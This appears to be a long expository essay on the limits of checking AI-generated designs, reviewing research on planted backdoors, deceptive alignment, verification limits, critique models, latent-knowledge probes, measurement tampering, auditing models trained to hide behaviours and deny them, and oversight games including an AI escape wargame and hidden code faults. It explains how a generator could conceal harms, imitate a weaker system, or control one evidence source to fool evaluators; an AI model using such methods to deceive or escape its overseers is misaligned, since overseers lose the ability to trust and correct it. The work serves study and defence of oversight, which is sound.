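4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the ordinary function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

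The defender sees the complete description of the function, the input, and as many random examples of the function's answers as it wants, but never the other function. Every answer is yes or no, so the answer alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. Engineers who can recognise a burst pipe in a simulation can simulate the input and don't need this game, which is meant for harms they wouldn't recognise in the output.

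The defender can win only if the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function had been altered.

### When rare backdoors are easy to catch

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. Christiano and colleagues measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function to match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Consider controllers that shut a valve whenever the pressure is above some limit. For a single reading, some limits shut the valve and others leave it open. But no limit shuts the valve at 3 bar and leaves it open at 5 bar, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension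 of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

With the best strategy, a defender with unlimited computing power loses with probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of one half, since it can always win half the time by guessing. It therefore wins almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. This makes rarer backdoors easier for the defender to catch, although they are harder to find by random testing.

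The defender wins by working out the original function's answer. It trains a new function on a sample of the suspect function's answers and uses it to predict the answer on the input it received. A small enough sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the new function will resemble the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. Hardly any functions in an inflexible class make one strange exception, so training is unlikely to reproduce the exception by accident.

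With a VC dimension of 10 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the proof shows that the defender's chance of losing is at most about 0.015%. With a VC dimension of a billion and ε of one in 10¹², that chance is at most about 1.5%. Triggers that rare almost always escaped the engineers' million random tests, but the defender has an easier job because it only has to judge an input that has already arrived. Engineers could therefore use this kind of defence to monitor the pumps while they run, but not to decide beforehand whether to accept the program.

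### When computing power is limited

The defender's method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders limited to polynomial time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use it and still win. They also give a rather artificial class that no such algorithm can learn but that a polynomial-time defender can protect.

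Decision trees are a more natural case in which defending takes less work than learning. A decision tree checks one sensor at a time, using each reading to choose the next sensor, until it reaches an answer. Suppose the original and altered trees each have at most 1,000 end points, every combination of readings is equally likely, and the trees differ on at most one combination in 10¹⁸. Each check at most halves the set of inputs that get the wrong answer, so the two trees must check at least 60 sensors between them on the trigger, and one of them must check at least 30. The chance that the original checks 30 or more sensors on a random input is at most 1,000 ÷ 2³⁰, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore count the checks and reject any input that needs 30 or more.

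For richer classes of function, the defender can't always succeed, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can detect certain planted behaviours, even if the attacker's computing power is also limited.

This result concerns the worst case, not every backdoor. It holds even when the defender has the full description of the function, so access to the function's internals is not always enough to detect a backdoor. Information about how the attacker made the function can be enough. Christiano and colleagues note that in their own example, knowing the attacker's secret would make the trigger easy to detect. For a program that the generator wrote, the equivalent would be a record of the generator's work, like the list of library books in the plagiarism example.

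ARC studied the game as a model of *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can behave badly later. It warns that the comparison is imperfect in both directions. A deceptive system's trigger is not random, because it depends on the system's reasoning about whether it is in training. A defender who trains new models to spot the deception may also produce new deceptive ones. But ordinary training is unlikely to hide a behaviour as precisely as the attacker in the theorem does.

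A generator that writes programs resembles the attacker more than a training process does, because it can plant a behaviour on purpose. It can also choose the trigger, which the rules of the game forbid. So only the result that favours the attacker covers this case, not the one that favours the defender.

### Three properties that no certificate can combine

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, applies similar reasoning to whole AI systems. Agarwal, an independent researcher, proved that no procedure for certifying that a system is aligned can have all three of these properties:

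- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: the certificate covers every input the system could receive.
- Tractability: the procedure runs in polynomial time.

A revised version in May 2026 replaced the generality property with completeness, meaning that the procedure certifies every aligned system, and cut the arguments from three to two. The first is that checking a neural network over all its possible inputs is computationally hard, so exact tools take exponential time in the worst case. The second is that a verifier that only tries inputs can try only finitely many. Agarwal calls these two independent barriers, but both lead to the conclusion that the three properties can't hold together. An evaluator who reads the network's weights avoids the second barrier but still faces the first.

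Any two of the properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete, and fast enough for small networks such as a machine's controller. Quicker methods can soundly certify a system for a limited range of inputs. Methods that score systems by a substitute measure, such as human ratings or benchmark results, are quick and apply to everything, but they can pass a misaligned system. Agarwal puts all current alignment evaluations in the last group.

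Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A quick, sound method could certify a part covering 49% of that region but was inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more. This illustrates the theorem but is only weak evidence for it, because an exact solver could probably settle the question for a network that small. The network was also only 95% accurate, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case the method was right not to certify the whole region.

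For the water company, a false pass is a failure of soundness, and the trilemma allows a sound and quick procedure if the company accepts losing some good designs. The theorem doesn't show how many. It holds whether the company loses one good design in a million or nearly all of them, and that difference matters far more to the company than the theorem does. The company would also need a formal definition of harm, as it would for an interactive proof.

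### Cases that look the same

Nobody can treat two cases differently if the cases look exactly the same to them. Mahran (2026), of the software company Incorta, builds a theory on this principle in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Mahran describes an evaluator by its *partition*, which sorts all possible cases into groups whose members the evaluator can't tell apart. The evaluator must give every case in a group the same verdict.

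Suppose the generator can offer the water company six coatings. The engineers know only the test results and never see the second column.

| Coating | Leaches by year ten | Rust test | Heat test | Trace analysis of the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Low | Clear | Nothing |
| B | No | Low | Clear | Nothing |
| C | Yes | Low | Clear | Faint trace |
| D | Yes | Low | Cloudy | Faint trace |
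| E | No | High | Clear | Nothing |
| F | No | High | Cloudy | Nothing |

The rust test sorts the coatings into two groups, ABCD and EF. The engineers must accept or reject A, B, C and D together, so they either buy two coatings that leach or reject two sound ones. Further analysis of the rust results won't change that, and neither will a second laboratory that weighs the rust instead of photographing it, as the first did.

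The heat test sorts them into ABCE and DF. It can't single out a leaching coating either, because F turns cloudy for some harmless reason. But the two tests together give the groups ABC, D, E and F, so D stands alone. Mahran proved that adding a monitor to a set lets the set tell more cases apart exactly when the new monitor separates two cases that none of the others can. A monitor's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to what it will add.

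C still looks the same as A and B until the company adds the trace analysis, which gives the groups AB, C, D, E and F. A and B remain together, but this does no harm because both are sound. The engineers only need to separate leaching coatings from sound ones and to know what the results mean, as with the unnamed fragment in the finished simulation.

### What questioning can show about the generator

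The same reasoning applies when the engineers test the generator's knowledge. If the generator can tell C from A and the engineers can't, it can describe both in the same words, as a weaker system would. Mahran proved that a system can exactly imitate any system no more discerning than itself, and that no evaluator who sees only behaviour will detect the imitation, however discerning the evaluator or hard the questions.

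An evaluator can catch the reverse deception, in which a system claims to see a difference it can't see. If a system misreads every 8 as a 3, it has to give the same reply to both, so an evaluator who can tell the numbers apart will expose the claim by trying both. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but they can't show that it lacks one unless the system cooperates. So a low score on a chemistry test isn't enough to support the company's argument that its generator doesn't know enough chemistry to hide a harm.

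Access to the generator's internals helps only if the tool can detect the relevant difference. A probe may give the same reading for A and C even though the generator's internal states differ, so identical readings don't show that the generator doesn't distinguish them.

The company also benefits from sources of evidence that the generator can't influence. Suppose the generator's software reports the heat test, while the engineers run the rust test themselves. The generator can report that D stayed clear, making D look like A, B or C. It can't make D look like E, because the engineers' rust result would contradict it. Mahran proved that if the evaluator checks its sources against each other, a system that controls one source can hide only distinctions that all the other sources miss. Asking the generator to explain itself in text it already controls doesn't add an independent source.

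This limits what a generator gains from concealment as it becomes more intelligent. Once it can tell apart every pair of coatings that the engineers group together, more intelligence doesn't make those groups any larger. The generator can find coatings like C more quickly, but it can't make E's rust look low unless it can interfere with the rust test.

The theory's main weakness as an account of evaluation is that it ignores how hard an answer can be to compute. An evaluator who reads all 600 digits of the flawed encryption key can distinguish it from every other key, so the evaluator's partition is as fine as possible, yet they still can't tell that the key is weak. Mahran would call this a failure of competence, not discrimination, and states that discrimination is necessary but not sufficient for competence. The partition theory therefore explains failures caused by missing information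 much better than failures caused by too little computing power or understanding. It also treats perception as exact, whereas real tests give noisy results.

### Ways around the limits

The results differ in what they cover and in what an evaluator can do to get around them.

| Result | What it covers | Does a cooperative generator help? | Does access to internals help? | Does a restricted format help? |
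|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | All programs at once | Yes, if it can supply a proof | No, the checker already has the code | Yes |
| Rare triggers | One design, tested at random | Yes, by naming the trigger | Yes, if someone can find the trigger there | Yes, if it leaves few enough inputs to try them all |
| Defence game with limited computing power | The worst case in a class of functions, with one input in hand | Yes, by revealing how it made the function | No, the defender already has the full description | Yes, as with decision trees |
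| Trilemma | All systems at once | Yes, where a short proof exists | Only against the argument about trying inputs | Yes, for small networks or limited inputs |
| Partition theory | One evaluator and the cases it may face | Yes, if the evaluator can perceive the evidence | Yes, if the tool separates the cases | Only if it exposes a difference the evaluator can perceive |

Cooperation helps in every row, but a generator that recognises a harm and is trying to get its design accepted has a reason not to cooperate. A restricted format depends less on the generator's cooperation. The water company could accept only coatings made from substances whose ageing it has studied for decades, but it would lose any better coatings the generator could make from other substances. Even then, two familiar substances may react in a way that nobody has studied, and a strong generator could discover the reaction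 before anyone else.

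## Experiments on drawing out flaws the model already knows

If a generator could discover a dangerous reaction before any chemist does, the water company would depend on getting that knowledge out of the generator. Since 2022 researchers have tested ways to do this with language models. Some train models to write *critiques*, statements of what is wrong with a design, and others read a model's internal activations. In most of these experiments the researchers planted the flaw themselves, so they can count how often an evaluator finds it.

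### Misleading summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained each of their models both to summarise some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game. Because the same model did both jobs, the researchers expected the critic to know about any mistake the summariser knew about.

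Paid reviewers then looked for as many flaws as possible in summaries of longer texts. For each summary, one reviewer worked alone and another also saw eight critiques from the best model. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone.

Some of those extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record what the flaw was. Reviewers found the recorded flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. So the critiques made reviewers much better at finding flaws without making their criticisms noticeably less valid,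 but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

A person invented those flaws, however, so when the critiques failed to help, the model may not have noticed anything wrong. The researchers used a different measurement to test whether the models noticed more than they wrote down.

### Telling that something is wrong without saying what

Suppose a model has written two summaries of the same text, and researchers want to keep the better one. They can ask the model how likely each summary is to contain a flaw and keep the one with the lower probability. Or they can have the model critique each summary, ask a person how serious the flaws it describes are, and keep the summary with the less serious flaws. If the first method picks better summaries, the model's probability estimates contain information that its critiques lack.

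Choosing summaries by verdicts gave better ones than choosing by critiques. Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing capability, and the gap stayed about the same. The results were mixed on four artificial tasks where a program could check every answer. Verdicts did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. Verdicts may have done worse relative to critiques on most of these tasks as the models grew, but the trend was not consistent.

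The researchers took this as a sign that even large models know things about their answers that they don't put into critiques. That is probably right, but what they leave out may not be particular flaws. A model might have learned that a certain writing style goes with careless summaries, and mark a summary down for its style without noticing any mistake in it. The measurement could also understate the gap between what a model knows and what it writes. A person checks the critiques, so a model can benefit from offering a low-confidence guess, whereas nobody corrects its verdicts.

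For the water company, a model with this gap might report a 90% chance that something is wrong with the coating without mentioning leaching. The engineers could refuse the coating, but they would be in the same position as a judge in a debate where the critic objects but can't point to a faulty step. They also wouldn't know what to change in the next formula.

### Code critics

OpenAI later tested critiques on real programming work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and explain each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

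Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in the language, reviewed the code without help and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and people who compared the reviews preferred the model's more than 80% of the time. The researchers thought the main reason was that the programmers wrote shorter reviews. The programmers also lacked knowledge of particular software libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

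People still preferred the model's reviews to human ones on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, though only 63% of the time. These bugs are more realistic than the planted ones, but a person had already caught each of them, so they can't show how well a critic does on mistakes that everyone misses.

Another test came closer to doing that. The researchers ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed supposedly flawless answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic, because the answers reviewed with critiques were ones it had already flagged, but the critic still found hundreds of errors that one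 human check had missed.

The critic also invents bugs. The more complaints it makes about a program, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but did not know which setting would be best for training. When people edited the critic's review, mostly by keeping or deleting its comments, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that reviewers preferred the work of a person teamed with the critic to that of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time.

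CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same version of the underlying model. A model can therefore often recognise bugs written by another model with the same starting point, though the model that wrote the code may not have recognised them at the time. The programs were also short, and the researchers did not study bugs that arise from interactions among many lines of code.

### Naming the right error

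If an experiment records only verdicts, an engineer who rejects the leaching coating for its smell rather than for the leaching counts as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of questions with worked solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts checked the solutions and described most of the errors. Researchers can therefore ask an evaluator whether a solution is flawed and then check whether it names the right flaw.

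The team tested five AI models from 2024 and early 2025. On hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as the best of the others at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at saying what the error was. Scoring only the verdicts would have hidden this difference. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones would presumably do better at both tasks.

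Human experts took the same tests on some of the collections. The table covers only flawed material.

| Material | Experts said it was flawed | Experts described the reference flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 90% | 85% |
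| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 87% | 87% |

The medical answers came from a version of GPT-4, and the team had deliberately chosen questions that it mostly got wrong. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could search the internet, yet they accepted more than half of the flawed answers. Nearly all of the AI models did better than an individual clinician at judging whether an answer was correct and at naming the error.

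The right-hand column probably understates what the experts knew. An expert's description counted only if an AI model matched it to the description on file, so an expert who found a different real flaw would get no credit. Even so, the gap is wide for law and programming and absent for Lojban, where a sentence usually breaks a definite rule of grammar.

The hardest test used arguments that judged correctly whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. Human programmers described the fault in only 26% of these arguments, and the models often missed it too. Recchia and colleagues noticed that people and models found errors more easily when the argument reached the wrong conclusion. Engineers will probably not notice if a critic rejects the leaching coating for a bad reason, because they can see that the coating deserved rejection.

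### When people already trust the model

A critique is useful only if its reader is prepared to disagree with the generator. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with people who mostly lacked expert knowledge of the subjects. The participants answered two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban. An AI model had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

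In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the model, but they would then have caught none of its errors.

Half of the participants also read two arguments from the model before their conversation, one for each possible answer. This didn't significantly improve their results overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This finding comes from an unplanned analysis and needs replication, but it suggests that reading arguments for both answers helps most in the cases that matter to an evaluator, where the model is wrong.

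Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question in several ways. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a system that deceives people consistently.

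The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to each judge GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The freelancers with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40% of the points were likely to help.

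After their research, the participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have treated each detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than anyone in the main study.

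GPT-4's errors were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so the study doesn't test whether people can find a harm that the generator recognises. But it shows how easily a generator could exploit the same habit. If a generator's report on the coating gives a hundred correct figures about rust, engineers who check twenty of them will trust the report more, including on subjects it leaves out.

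### Reading activations when the answers are wrong

Unlike critiques, which depend on what the model writes, the other approach tries to read the model's latent knowledge directly. An early demonstration, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), used a probe to look for an internal signal that behaves consistently when a statement is replaced by its opposite. Misleading examples in the prompt cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%.

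*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) set up a sharper conflict between what a model knows and what it answers. The researchers trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In addition questions with Bob's name, for example, the models accepted a total whose first digit was one too high. The models had also learned the right answers, so the researchers could check whether a probe would find them.

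The evaluator had full access to the model's activations but could train the probe only on Alice's questions. This recreates the problem with SmartVault's reporter. The probe may learn to detect what is true or to predict the model's answer. The two are the same on Alice's questions, so only Bob's questions can show which one it has learned.

Probes that read the middle layers of the network mostly followed the truth, while those that read later layers, closer to the output, sometimes followed the model's answer instead. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between Bob's performance and Alice's.

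The probe recovered 75% in a harder test, in which it was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. It had a 79% chance of ranking a true statement above a false one, compared with 87% for a probe trained and tested on Alice's answers.

The average covers large differences between topics. In the same test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in but only 40% on school science questions, so an evaluator who tried the probe on geography alone would have trusted it too much. For one model, average recovery across all the probes fell from 63% to 41% when the researchers gave each question one of ten or more phrasings at random.

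A second method records what the probes usually show on Alice's easy questions and flags cases that look different, without trying to learn the answer. On average, the best version ranked a question for Bob as more unusual than an equally hard question for Alice 95% of the time. It was weaker on a few subjects, including science questions. The method resembles ARC's idea of mechanistic anomaly detection. It gives an evaluator a reason to look more closely but doesn't show what is wrong.

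### Checks that pass for the wrong reason

A generator could also get a bad design accepted by interfering with the tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets of cases in which several checks all pass, sometimes because the outcome is good and sometimes because something has made them all pass despite a bad outcome.

One collection is a small computer version of SmartVault. A program puts a diamond into a list that represents the vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then make changes to it. Three checks test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one case the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has changed the program so that the shininess and description checks always pass.

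The evaluator sees the program and the check results, and has a model trained to predict those results. It also has a set of simple cases in which nobody has fooled the checks, but it isn't told whether the diamond is there in the harder cases. On this collection, four methods did better than the researchers' simple baselines.

One of the better methods uses cases in which the checks disagree. If two checks pass and one fails, the case may be a failed attempt to fool all three. The researchers trained a probe to recognise the model's activations in those cases, then applied it to cases where every check passed. It did best on stories about an AI system that has to earn a profit and may deceive its auditor, though it was far from perfect. The method needs failed attempts to learn from, and a strong generator might produce very few.

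No method worked well on the collection closest to everyday programming, where the evaluator has to tell whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and it passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The more elaborate methods did no better than the simple ones. The models could hardly predict whether a function would pass its tests, so they may not have known which functions were wrong. If so, the failure doesn't count against the methods, because the models had little knowledge to draw out.

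In all four collections, the researchers designed the deceptive cases themselves. No model learned to fool the checks in order to earn a reward.

### Searching a model for a hidden behaviour

In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a secret tendency and ask someone else to find it. Earlier games covered too few models to show which methods work in general. In one of them, in 2025, Anthropic had teams search a model for a hidden objective. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some flatter the user or promote themselves, some oppose AI regulation, and some are secretly loyal to a particular country.

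The researchers planted the behaviours by training some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which suggests they had some knowledge of it. So the researchers trained them further to stop them from confessing. The stronger version of this training explicitly penalised confessions.

The investigator was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the suspect model and had one extra tool in each trial. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

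| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Many passages for the suspect to continue as plain text, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the suspect write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many openings that the suspect must use to begin its reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the suspect's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

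The three best tools need no access to the suspect model's internals. Tools that use the internals helped a little with models trained on documents and weakly trained against confessing. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations, and some made matters worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator might use it too little, miss the useful part of its output, or fail to turn the evidence into a guess. A water company could likewise own an instrument that detects the contaminant and still buy the coating because nobody understood the reading.

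Repeating the audit helps less than the averages suggest. If each audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But the misses were systematic. With conversation alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With summaries from the other auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the deference in 41. That program lowered the average success rate but was still useful, because it helped find behaviour that conversation tended to miss.

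A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might well find more flaws, though a stronger suspect might also hide more. These suspects learned to resist only the kinds of question used in training.

### What planted flaws leave out

Planting a flaw in a model can leave traces that would be absent if the model had discovered the flaw itself. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents but helped much less with models trained on conversations. Both groups had the same behaviours, so much of the difference came from how the researchers had planted them. Simple tools can sometimes recover the subject of the training documents. If the generator worked out from its chemistry data that the coating leaches, nobody wrote training documents about it, so a search for such traces would find nothing.

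Researchers can also plant only flaws they can think of. Each of the 14 behaviours and each planted bug has a short description, unlike a slowly rising concentration of a fragment that no chemist has named. Saunders and colleagues say their approach doesn't address problems a model can't put into words. Mallen's probes don't need words from the model, but they need example questions with known answers, and nobody can write those for a harm nobody has imagined.

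In an auditing game, the investigator knows there is something to find. Suppose instead that a company audits 100 models and only one has a hidden behaviour. The audits produce 1,000 guesses, and at the success rate for conversation alone there is about a one in three chance that at least one of them is right. The company would have to test all 1,000 to find out. Testing is feasible for a guess such as "it flatters users", which a few conversations can confirm, but much harder for one such as "it will behave differently in 2032".

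Planted flaws are also rarely chosen to exploit one particular evaluator's weaknesses, as a generator's flaws might be. The bugs planted for the code critics are a partial exception, because the programmers tried them on a critic first. This made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the critics and the research team to spot. But the programmers only needed bugs that a critic missed once in three tries. A generator that could test its designs on the evaluator thousands of times could be far more selective.

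Researchers can't easily do without planted flaws, however. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code that nobody had tampered with, the critics were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspected this was because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to compare it with.

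## Experiments on the gap between generator and evaluator

The critics and probes in the last section mostly examined models of roughly their own strength. The water company has a harder problem because its generator is better at chemistry than any of its checkers. The company needs to know how fast detection falls as that gap grows. Researchers have studied this by using language models of different strengths as generator and evaluator, and counting what the evaluator misses.

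### Rating both sides

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made the most systematic attempt. They treat oversight as a game that either the evaluator or the generator wins, and they score both sides with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the generator's rating in a game is D points above the evaluator's, the evaluator wins with probability

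1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

With equal ratings that is 50%. A 200-point gap brings it down to 24%, and a 400-point gap to 9%.

In each game, a model gets one rating as an evaluator and another as a generator, based on its results against all the other models. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They use the Arena rating to measure general ability, though they acknowledge that some models win votes because people like the way they answer.

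A model's skill at a game is expected to rise in a straight line with its general ability, with a flat stretch at each end. A model too weak to follow the rules gains nothing from a little more ability, and a model that already plays as well as anyone can has no room to improve.

Performance in a counting game went through three stages as model ability increased. Two players count up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending their turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Weak models often broke the rules, middling ones improved steadily with ability, and the strongest all found the winning method, so further ability did not improve their play.

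In some games the evaluator has a winning method, as the engineer does when questioning the generator about the pump program. Once the evaluator has learned it, even a generator without limits loses. In other games the generator has the winning method, and a more capable evaluator doesn't help. Ratings of models that are still improving can't show which side has the winning method when the evaluator checks a coating.

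### Four games

The 14 models ranged from a small Llama model made by Meta, with an Arena rating of 1,103, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 1,377. They played four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers and one secret killer talk and then vote on whom to expel. The villagers are the evaluators.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source text picks a side.
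- In Backdoor Code, the generator hides a fault in a program and the evaluator looks for it.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company plans its escape over five months while a monitor plans to contain it. Another model decides what happens.

The conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the evaluator's projected success when the generator is 400 Arena points stronger.

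| Game | What happens as general ability rises | Evaluator's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, evaluators faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, generators faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Both sides improve, evaluators faster | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also projections. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so Engels and colleagues had to extend their fitted lines beyond the observed range, and they assumed that skill does not level off.

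The slopes may be more informative than the rates. If evaluators improve faster than generators and the gap between them stays at 400 points, oversight gets easier as both sides advance. If the generator improves and the evaluator does not, no slope is enough for the evaluator to keep up. In the team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the evaluator's chance of winning falls almost to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points.

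### Hiding a fault in a program

Backdoor Code comes closest to the water company's problem, because the generator creates a fault on purpose and must show that it understands the fault. The generator receives a working solution to one of 225 competition programming problems. It thinks of five ways to hide a fault, picks one, alters the code, and names an input that triggers the fault. The altered program must pass all the problem's tests, which the generator can't see, and must fail on the named input. The generator gets up to five attempts. The evaluator then reads the problem and the altered program and judges the program five times, and the majority verdict counts as its answer.

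The generator loses if it never produces a working fault, which happened often at every level of ability. The evaluator's 10% win rate therefore includes games it would have won without checking anything.

Engels and colleagues found that stronger generators won more often because they produced more working faults. Those faults were no more likely to escape the evaluator than working faults from weaker models. The advantage from producing more working faults can't grow once a generator produces one every time, so the projection may exaggerate how badly evaluators will do.

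However, these generators had little chance to learn to hide faults, because they were following a prompt and never found out which faults the evaluator had missed. Wentworth worries about a generator that would search for faults the evaluator misses.

The game also doesn't measure false alarms, because every program that reached the evaluator contained a fault. And the evaluator didn't have to name the fault, which the experts in *FindTheFlaws* often couldn't do.

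### A chain of evaluators

Many leading AI companies hope to bridge a large gap between generator and evaluator in small steps. The water company's trusted checker would vet a slightly stronger checker, which would vet one stronger still, until the last one judged the generator. This works only if every check in the chain is reliable.

Whether a chain of checks helps depends on the game. Suppose an evaluator and a generator of equal general ability are evenly matched, and each gains 100 points in the game for every 100 points of general ability. One check across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time. If two checks each cover a 200-point gap, each succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works only 6% of the time.

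If the game gives evaluators an 800-point advantage over generators of the same general ability, and the gap is 1,200 points, a single check again succeeds 9% of the time. A chain of seven checks, each across about 171 points, succeeds 83% of the time, because each check succeeds about 97% of the time.

Chaining can therefore increase an advantage that evaluators already have. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two links were best for a middle range of gaps, but a single check was best for larger gaps, because the generators' skill eventually overtakes the evaluators'. The success rates at 400 points are already those for the best number of links.

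The calculation treats the links as independent, but in practice a flawed checker that got past the second link would judge the third, and could let through the same kind of flaw. Engels and colleagues tested only single links and warn that errors may build up along a real chain.

### Debaters and advisers

The Debate game builds on two trials from 2024. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan and colleagues asked judges two-choice questions about texts the judges couldn't read. After a debate between two models that had read the text, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

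Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, and used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, on every kind of task when the adviser was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one. But debate reliably beat a judge working alone only when the judge couldn't read the text the questions were about, and results on the other tasks were mixed. The early successes therefore owed a good deal to the judge's lack of information, which a debater can supply by quoting the text, whereas a gap in reasoning is harder to close.

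### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

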